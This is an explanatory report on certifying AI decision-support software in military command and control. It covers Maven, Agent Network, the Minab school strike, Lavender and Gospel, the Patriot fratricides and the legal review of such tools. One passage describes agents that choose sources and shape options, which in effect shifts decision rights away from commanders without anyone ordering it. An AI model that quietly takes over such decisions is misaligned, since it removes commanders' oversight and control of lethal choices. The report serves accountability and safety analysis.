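# Certifying AI decision support in military command and control

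## What these systems do and what certification means

A military decision support system is software that informs or recommends while a human formally decides. Armed forces use such systems to merge reports from many sensors, pick out possible targets, draft plans and propose which units to send where. Many recent systems contain artificial intelligence (AI). Certification is a formal finding by a named authority that a system meets stated claims for a stated use and period. Aviation regulators, for example, certify engines before airlines may fly them. Software that advises on the use of force is harder to certify, partly because of how it works and partly because its effect depends on how the person reading the advice responds.

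### Command, control and four uses

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, and the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. Command means setting the intent and the initial conditions, such as ordering two brigades to hold a crossing until Thursday and keep artillery fire away from the town. Control means adjusting as events unfold, such as moving the engineers up and having one brigade wait when the bridge collapses. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, adopt this account partly because it leaves open who, or what, performs each job. An observer can then say that software has taken over part of the control of a force without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

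Decision support can be used to maintain the common operating picture, the shared map of who is where. Richard and colleagues imagine a group of warships whose system merges surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustics and allied reports. When the map has a gap, the system chooses which platform to query, and each new watch inherits the resulting map. A mistake here appears as a false or missing ship on the map rather than as a bad recommendation, and later decisions build on it.

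In target nomination, software searches imagery and other intelligence for objects that a commander might attack, and presents candidates to a human. The same technique can also be used to review an existing list. For example, a hypothetical system called the site-review aid reviews 400 listed military sites each day, 8 of which have become civilian, and marks every site "confirmed" or "re-verify". Its certificate allows it to miss at most 5% of the changed sites and to flag at most 10% of the unchanged ones. All these figures are invented.

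Software can also propose courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning system receives a campaign objective, assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection questions to subordinate programs, and combines their answers into options. It keeps its planning history, so earlier options shape later ones. When the enemy moves or the weather changes, it reorders its priorities without being prompted.

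The remaining use is force allocation, in which the software tracks which units are ready, worn down or free and proposes new tasks for them. US Indo-Pacific Command is working on a related tool for supplies. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it to a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* as "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk".

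### Four kinds of software

A certifier can infer little about the underlying software from these uses. Four kinds of software perform most of these tasks, and they differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out | Example in C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Pixels from a drone, aircraft or satellite | A label from a fixed list, usually with a score | Spotting launchers; re-checking listed sites |
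| Optimiser | Units, tasks, distances and limits, plus a formula for what counts as better | An assignment or schedule that scores well on the formula | Matching aircraft to targets or trucks to loads |
| Language model | Text, and in many current models images | New text | Summarising cables; drafting options |
| Agent | A goal, with access to sources and tools | A trajectory: the whole sequence of steps, queries and tool calls that leads to an output | Scanning intelligence systems and presenting options |

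A classifier has few possible answers, so a tester with correctly labelled images can count its errors. The site-review aid is a classifier with two possible marks. An optimiser can calculate correctly from a wrong formula, such as one that rewards fast delivery but ignores the danger to drivers. Language models are harder to test because the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and a long report can be summarised well in many ways, so there is no single correct wording to compare a summary with.

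An agent usually has a language model inside it. Richard and colleagues describe the rest as scaffolding: memory, tools, and a control loop that keeps calling the model until the task is done. Each step depends on the one before, so small variations can add up, and two runs from an identical start may end very differently. An agent that keeps its memory between sessions also changes after testing, even if nobody updates it. Richard and colleagues' doubts about testing concern agents of this kind. They exclude rule-based software, older machine learning and single-answer language models from their analysis, so their paper does not show that a plain image classifier is hard to certify.

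### What is in service

The Pentagon's flagship platform for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir Technologies supplies. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 so that software could search drone video and alert analysts. By Stanley's account, those analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the video. The present system takes in much more, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply-chain data.

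Stanley publicly described the sequence in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A few mouse clicks turn an object into a detection, which enters a workflow. The software then helps staff compare courses of action and find the best asset for attacking the target, and they "action" the target in the same system. A single product therefore covers nearly all the uses above, and a finding about its object detection would give a commander no evidence about its proposed plans.

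Use of Maven has grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. At the same conference, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials claim more than 2,000 targets for the first 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

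These figures come from officials and measure volume. Stanley also wrote in his testimony that targeting timelines had been cut "from days into seconds" and that the question was no longer whether the approach works. He gave no figure for wrong or missed identifications, and a certifier would need that figure before any of the others.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Palantir had already described a related Maven programme, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as a programme of record from 2023. Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of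 rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. DefenseScoop also reported that he told the research and engineering office to adjust his memo's timelines if any transition task would harm delivery to the troops, so a test that slowed delivery could in principle be postponed.

Nearly two months after the deadline, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still wrote of a directive to make Maven a programme of record and did not report the change as complete. The office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, had become the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with existing programmes to continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who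 directs the Maven programme, and an anonymous source told her that the officer who had held the post no longer does. The refusal matters for certification because accountability for a certificate starts with a named person.

An unnamed former senior defence official quoted by DefenseScoop was watching to see which of two kinds of platform Maven becomes. A platform for awareness and information-sharing comes up with targets and turns them over to humans for review, while a command-and-control platform might be used for "doing targeting off of it". The official called these fundamentally different. The distinction matters more for certification than the budget line does, because claims that suit the first use would not cover the second, even if the code stayed the same.

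The code also changes. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that specialists on the operations floor of US Transportation Command built about 33 applications in two weeks during Epic Fury and deployed them in Maven. Operators brought a problem and expected a first version within 24 hours. One tool summarised diplomatic cables about access and overflight, and another filled gaps in fuel data. About half of the applications remain in use. The account comes from an interview with one official, and the outlet found no second source for the count. If it is roughly right, a certificate for "Maven" would have been out of date within days, and a certifier would have to decide which parts of the system each finding covers.

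The Pentagon's next step is Agent Network, a group of AI agents. The news site MeriTalk dates the announcement to 25 June 2026. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and the southern Americas, are partners in the project, which builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a newer company, Lumbra.

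Officials said in the release that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that it will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. They did not say who will test it, what it must achieve to pass, or who will oversee it. The first assurance also means less than it seems to, because an agent that picks the sources and writes the options has shaped the decision before the commander sees it. Richard and colleagues go further and treat the choice of sources as a transfer of decision rights, which can happen without anyone in the organisation ordering it.

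### Why a recommendation is harder to certify than a component

A bench test can show whether a fuel pump holds its rated pressure, which is what the aircraft needs from it. A decision support system produces a recommendation, whose effect also depends on what people do with it.

Suppose the invented site-review aid performs exactly at the limits of its certificate. On an average day it flags 7.6 of the 8 changed sites and 39.2 of the 392 unchanged ones, so roughly five in six of its 47 or so flags are false alarms. Analysts who notice this may start to dismiss flags with little scrutiny. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct flags (another invented figure), 1.9 changed sites stay on the list, in addition to the 0.4 that the aid missed. The total is 2.3 of the 8 changed sites, or 29%, even though the aid itself missed only the 5% that its certificate allows.

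Operators can also trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. An analyst may accept a "confirmed" mark even when a recent photograph on the next screen shows a playground. Commanders want calibrated reliance, which means that operators accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. This depends on both the operator and the software, so testing the software alone cannot establish it. Richard and colleagues list eight criteria of effective C2, including the quality of information, shared awareness, the timeliness of decisions and calibrated trust. A laboratory could measure the quality of information from the software's output, but measuring most of the other criteria requires people to take part in the test.

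The other difficulty is that the right answer may never be known. A commander picks one course of action, and the alternatives never happen. An attack may succeed despite poor advice because the enemy was weak. Even the site-review aid, which deals in plain facts, has this problem in service. If analysts recheck only the sites it flags, nobody checks the ones it marks "confirmed", and a miss may stay hidden until after a strike. Testers can partly avoid the problem by using archived cases with known outcomes, but this measures performance only on past cases.

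### From a test to a decision

In official promises, "testing" can refer to several different activities. Richard and colleagues use "testing" to mean generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and "evaluation" to mean judging that data against stated criteria. For the invented aid, testers would run it on archived images of sites and record every mark it made. Evaluators would calculate the share of changed sites it missed, compare that with the 5% limit, and ask whether the archive was varied enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

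Certification comes after both. Someone with the authority to certify signs a finding that the aid meets its claims for a specific use, under set conditions, until a set date. Legal review separately determines whether the armed force may lawfully use the system as it intends, above all under the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. An aid could meet both of its error limits and still fail legal review, for example because the planned procedure left no time for anyone to re-verify a flagged site.

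Whoever decides whether to field a system weighs all of this against operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues note that this authority typically sits outside the test organisation. A commander might decline to use a certified aid for lack of analysts to handle 47 flags a day, or might field an uncertified one in an emergency. Fielding the uncertified aid may be defensible, but the record should then show that someone accepted the risk, not that the system passed.

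The assurance case connects these acts. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. The claim for the invented aid might be its 5% limit in one named region. The evidence would be its record on the archive, and the argument would give reasons to expect next month's images to resemble the archived ones. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak point for agents. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, focusing on American, British and NATO practice, and concluded that test results can satisfy every process requirement without justifying the inference from behaviour in tests to behaviour in the field. They reasoned mainly from the properties of agents and test methods and acknowledge that they ran no experiments.

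They can address this by claiming less and setting out the limits in a behavioural envelope, a written statement of the role, conditions, inputs, outputs and error rates within which an armed force trusts a system. The envelope for the invented aid would state that the aid re-checks listed sites and never nominates new ones, and specify which regions and kinds of imagery its error limits cover. The certificate would not apply outside those bounds. Richard and colleagues find that the documented record can't support broad claims about how an agentic system behaves, but that narrower claims, including those about a bounded mission, could be supported if the methods mature.

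It is unclear whether any military publicly issues a certificate of this kind today. The Pentagon's own statements about the two American systems, the Agent Network release and Stanley's testimony, do not mention a certificate with error rates, a named certifying authority and an expiry date. The closest equivalent in the Maven reporting is the role of authorising official, which Feinberg's memo moves from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the research and engineering office. In US government practice, this official makes a formal, named decision to accept the security risk of running an information system. That decision covers matters such as intrusion and data loss, and it need not state how often the software's recommendations are wrong. Other armed forces may go further, and so may classified programmes, which Richard and colleagues warn could be closing some of these gaps.

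## How fielded systems have failed

Armed forces have used automated advice in combat for decades, and some of its failures show what a certificate would need to cover. The latest is the American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, which followed a planning process built around the Maven Smart System. The Israeli army reportedly uses Lavender and Gospel to help find targets in Gaza, which has raised the question of how much analysts check each target before approving it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. None of these systems is publicly known to have had a certificate with error rates and an expiry date, so saying what one would have prevented takes some guesswork.

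### The Minab strike and its inquiries

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the fullest account of the causes, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

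President Trump at one point blamed Iran for the school strike, without evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported in June.

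The findings on the Iran school strike reached Centcom in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by mid-October. Officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

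Nearly everything known about the causes of the strike comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts are mostly consistent, but some of them may be describing the same unpublished document. United Nations investigators have publicly reported that they found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. They said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

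### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the compound together, and images from 2016 show a separate entrance for the school and a fence between it and the compound. These details appear in *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), in which the Turkish outlet Harici retells a CNN report of 7 July. The Los Angeles Times describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

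At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times's June article. The tool had no link to the official database from which the US develops targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

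That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which record the places that forces must not attack. At least two tools in which analysts comment on imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB. The loss of the 2019 remark therefore reflected a general problem, since any remark in those tools would have reached the target list only if someone copied it over.

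The imagery was old but probably recent enough to show the school. According to New York Times reporting cited in the June article, targeting staff used images that had not been updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The dividing walls appear to have been complete by 2017, and the playground was visible from above in 2018, so images from 2019 should have shown a school. If the seven-year figure is right, staff had evidence of the change and either did not look at it or did not compare it with the entry. CNN's sources describe the underlying records as more than ten years old, which would be consistent with the label predating the fence.

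Before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of records but ran out of time. According to Harici, they started with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed facilities ranked lower, presumably because buildings don't move, although their use can change.

Both databases contained automatic warnings that old records needed fresh review, and adding a target to a strike list required a senior officer's approval. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to a later CNN summary carried by the local broadcaster KEYT. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." Centcom declined to comment, citing the investigation.

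In early reporting, one person told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was also a target, but did not know whether the US had hit the school by mistake or taken the building for the depot. Later accounts suggest the cause was the site's own uncorrected entry. A certifier would need different checks to catch a wrong label than to catch a wrong aim point.

### What staff expected of Maven

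The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and ended up on the list of recommended targets for the first day. The Los Angeles Times does not establish whether software or staff put it on that list. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and people involved in the inquiry said it had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared the list beforehand, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

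Human checks might have caught the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step on the opening day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

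The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. No such team reviewed the Minab site, partly because cuts had left Centcom with one specialist, down from ten, and partly because planners had decided not to involve the group. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told the Los Angeles Times. Nobody has explained why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often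 come to a working understanding that differs from the contract.

Even if Palantir's statement is entirely accurate, it describes a serious gap. Palantir did not regard checking the intelligence as its job, while some users believed that its product was doing so. A commander who listened only to the staff might have assumed that the check was in place, even though the contract would have shown that it was missing.

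CNN's report of built-in warnings complicates this account. If the databases already marked old records, Maven may not have shown staff the marks, or staff may have seen them and senior officers may have approved the targets anyway. The published accounts do not establish whether a warning on a database record also appears in Maven. A certifier would have to test separately whether warnings pass from the databases to Maven, because they could be lost in the transfer even if each system works as designed.

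After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but nobody can say how well it works without a count of missed problems and false alarms.

### Human error and machine error

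In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran, and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

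Albergotti's account of the process supports this view. The compound was a fixed target that had probably been on a human-compiled list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked over the list again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If one noticed an anomaly, common practice was to have computer vision software compare old and new images in detail. The software would therefore have helped only after a reviewer became suspicious, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to be.

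Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. Palantir's later addition gives this argument some support. But it is still a comparison between what people did and what software might have done, and nobody has published a test of such software on old target records.

The March reports and the later ones mostly address different questions. People entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, and no public evidence suggests that an algorithm mistook the school for a naval base. But officials involved in the inquiry blame overreliance on AI, because staff trusted software to catch an error that others had left in the data. Human error in the label doesn't rule out a failure in how staff and the software worked together.

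The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude had any role in ranking the Minab site.

### What a certificate would have had to require at Minab

A certificate for the accuracy of Maven's object detection would have been irrelevant. The invented site-review aid shows why an error rate alone offers little protection against old data. Suppose that for 4 of the 8 changed sites, the newest available image was taken before the change. Those images show no change to detect, so the aid marks all four sites "confirmed". If it also misses 5% of the other four, it misses an average of 4.2 of the 8, or about 53%, even though it handles every image exactly as it did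 in testing. These figures are invented.

The certificate would therefore have needed a condition on inputs, and requiring "recent imagery" would have been too loose. Images from 2019 showed the change and might have met a generous age limit. A rule based on the date of the last review might also have failed, because staff had looked at the building several times after 2019. A better rule would be based on when someone last compared the site's label with a current image and recorded a reason for keeping it. It would also require a check for unresolved remarks about the site in every tool, connected or not.

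The document would also have needed a plain list of the checks Maven did not perform, placed where staff approving targets would read it. "This system does not check the age or consistency of target intelligence" would have contradicted the mistaken expectation. The document should also have named the office that did perform the check. It would have had to set a limit on tempo, based on how many targets the available reviewers could examine properly in the time given.

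There are good reasons to doubt that these measures would have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, commanders approved the targets despite warnings, so they might also have dismissed an age limit in a certificate. A runtime gate, which blocks an output until someone resolves the problem, would have been harder to ignore. But much of the intelligence behind the first targets was reportedly over ten years old, so a strict gate would have blocked many of them at once, and leaders who wanted an overwhelming attack might have ordered staff to disable it. The certificate would then have produced a record of who accepted the risk, which would help an inquiry but would not have protected the people in the school.

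Certification also needs a way to turn failures into corrections, and the response in the months after the strike was discouraging. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, ending with a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon had not ordered that last stage by early July, and that Centcom had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders still launching strikes could have used that review to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Even if so, people using the same databases had no published correction to work from.

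### Lavender and Gospel

At Minab, a human error passed through a software-supported process. In the Israeli case, the software itself reportedly made errors, and reviewers had little chance of finding them.

The Israeli army has acknowledged using Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023, the army's website said that the system produced targets quickly and that a human analyst checked each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, had earlier said that a targeting system of this kind produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 conflict in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 in a year. The army has not published an error rate, so the figures show only that output rose sharply.

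Lavender reportedly assigns people in Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Staff had manually checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% belonged to such a group. After that, officers said, the army allowed them to treat the list as approved without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

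One source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, a single reviewer could clear 37,000 names in about 206 hours. More importantly, the reported check could catch only one kind of error. It would remove a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but a male civilian with a similar name, or with a phone that once belonged to a militant, would stay on the list. The check would therefore have left most of the 10% of names marked in error. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

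The army denies this account. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous and the army has released no logs, so outsiders cannot resolve the dispute. The two accounts differ on which records analysts opened before approving a target and how long they spent on them, which a certifier could measure.

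A certificate would first have had to specify the software's purpose, then the definition of a militant and the score at which the software marks someone. A list that is 90% right may be a useful starting point for an investigation, but treating it as permission to kill is very different. Abraham's sources said that the army changed how broadly it defined a militant, and that a looser definition included police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure would no longer apply after such a change, even if the software stayed the same. The figure also doesn't measure how many actual militants the software missed, because the sample reportedly contained only people it had marked.

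But by Abraham's account, the army knew about the errors and approved the list anyway. If that is right, a lack of information about accuracy was not the problem. A certifying authority inside the same chain of command could have recorded the 10% error rate and still certified the system.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and can fire on them automatically. It used no modern machine learning in 2003. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

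The British inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that category were broad because they had to cover many missile types from around the world. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification signal had also probably failed.

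In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Patriot System Performance*. The board praised the system's record against ballistic missiles and identified three shortfalls. First, the electronic equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly. Second, Patriot and other air defence systems did not share enough information, although people tended to assume they did. Third, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was a poor match for the war, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow.

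In Iraq, the Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. Two aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,500 sorties, which would look like an excellent error rate in a test report. Yet if Patriot engaged those nine missiles and the two aircraft, two of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. Friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that even very rare mistakes made up a large share of engagements.

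A certificate could have helped here more clearly than in the other cases, by limiting automatic operation to the conditions that justified it. It might have allowed that mode only during heavy missile attacks, and required batteries to hold fire and consult higher headquarters when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Someone would still have had to notice that the war no longer matched the conditions the certificate covered, which would have been hard for a crew with a minute to act and no wider air picture.

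Certification would have done less about the identification equipment. The Board noted that the equipment's weaknesses had shown up in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Another test would only have confirmed what the army already knew. Certifying Patriot alone could also have missed the weak links between it and the other air defence systems, just as certifying Maven alone could miss a warning that never leaves the target database.

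### Conditions and warning signs

The entries for Minab and Lavender rest largely on unnamed officials, and the Israeli army denies the account of Lavender.

| Case | Failure | Missing condition | Visible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab: target data | A school kept its old label as a military site | A dated comparison of each label with current imagery, and a search for unresolved remarks | The 2019 remark; automatic alerts on old records |
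| Minab: use of Maven | Staff expected the software to flag stale intelligence | A list of checks that the system does not perform, with a named office for each | Users' expectations differed from the contract |
| Gospel | Output rose with no published error rate | An error rate for the whole process, and a daily limit tied to the number of analysts | 100 targets a day where the army once found about 50 a year |
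| Lavender | Reviewers reportedly approved names without examining the evidence | A fixed purpose, definition and score, plus a minimum content for each review | About 10% errors in the army's own sample; reviews of about 20 seconds |
| Patriot | Batteries shot down two friendly aircraft | Automatic operation only under heavy missile attack | Poor performance of identification equipment in exercises |

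## Who must approve a system, and under what rules

No treaty requires an armed force to certify a decision aid. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan attacks, and each country's own policies determine who tests the software, who accepts the risk and who may refuse it. Britain has a mandatory policy that explicitly covers decision support. American rules are most detailed for weapons that select their own targets and much vaguer for software that advises a person.

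### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the duty is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty (legal scholar Natali Gbele, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty varies with the time, information and equipment available.

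Gbele cites a report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Under that report, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must ensure that their forces use the available technical means to identify those targets. Under this standard, a force that has a reliable AI aid may have to use it where people alone would miss more errors, but the force also needs grounds for believing the aid is reliable.

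She concludes that commanders must assess the AI system as well as the target. Her argument doesn't depend on Maven's part in the Minab strike, which she treats as an open question. But a commander can't audit a neural network in the middle of an operation. Commanders can fulfil this duty only if specialists assess the system beforehand and give them a short statement of the findings, which is what a certificate provides.

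Lawyers judge a commander's decision, without hindsight, by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. They developed this test mainly for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they reason similarly about precautions. The test does not excuse a commander who ignored information that was easy to obtain.

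Whether a commander can reasonably rely on the invented site-review aid depends on the circumstances. At the limits of its certificate, the aid marks about 353 sites "confirmed" each day, and on average 0.4 of them are civilian, or roughly 1 in 880, compared with 1 in 50 on the original list. A commander with minutes to act might reasonably rely on the mark. The aid is just as accurate for a commander who had weeks to plan, but relying on it would be much harder to defend because that commander could have asked an analyst to open a current image. The certificate can also count against a commander who relies on the aid outside its limits. If it excluded images more than 30 days old (another invented limit), the commander had been warned that it did not cover a mark based on an image from last year.

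### Does Article 36 cover software that advises?

Article 36 of the same protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties and carry out these reviews, while the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The treaty doesn't define "means" or "method", and lawyers disagree about whether a decision aid is either.

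Those who would exclude decision aids from Article 36 reviews base their case on the article's purpose. It follows a rule against weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering, and they argue that a program that ranks targets injures nobody, while the missile that does has had its own review. If everything that influenced an attack counted as a means of warfare, governments would have to review maps, radios and weather forecasts. They add that Article 57 already requires care in each attack, and that a procedure built for buying munitions would be hard to apply to software that changes every week.

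On the other side, the treaty's wording is broader than "weapon", and its drafters presumably intended the extra words to have an effect. An aid that classifies people or buildings also differs from a map because it applies a rule about what counts as a target. If that rule is legally wrong, the mistake affects every attack that relies on it. One example is the reported Israeli definition of a militant that included police and civil defence workers. An officer looking at one name on a list would have little chance of noticing the problem, but a reviewer who read the definition before anyone used the software could have found it.

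The comparison with maps shows that Article 36 cannot cover every decision aid, but it could still cover software that classifies or nominates targets and exclude a program that schedules fuel deliveries. This narrower reading seems better, though state practice has not settled the question. Gbele avoids the dispute by relying on Article 57, which applies to a specific attack whatever the software's legal status. However, this approach places the burden on a commander late in the process, when the definitions and staffing are hard to change. A government may still review a decision aid voluntarily.

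A reviewer of a missile asks about things like its accuracy and the injuries it causes. A review of a decision aid would have to start with its intended use, because the same software could be lawful for choosing which sites to re-inspect but unlawful as the sole basis for a strike. The reviewer would then read the definitions written into the software or its training labels. Because the law treats the two mistakes very differently, the reviewer would want separate error rates for civilians marked as military and for military objects missed. The reviewer would also check whether users can open the evidence behind a recommendation.

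The time needed to resolve flags can also affect approval. Suppose each of the site-review aid's 47 daily flags takes an analyst 20 minutes to resolve, for a total of almost 16 hours of work a day. A unit with one analyst on an eight-hour shift would leave about half the flags unresolved, and a reviewer could reasonably reject the procedure until the unit found more staff or kept unresolved sites off the strike list. The aid and these figures are invented.

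### Britain's directive

Britain's main rules are in a Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, whose current public text is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its examples include decision support tools, including those that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, as well as object recognition and some command and control software. It excludes ordinary office assistants where the risk from their output is low. Using one to summarise intelligence for a strike would presumably bring it within scope.

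Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that suitable assurance is in place. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The same officer must be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy, so a British headquarters couldn't rely on an American approval alone. The organisations' executive boards send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

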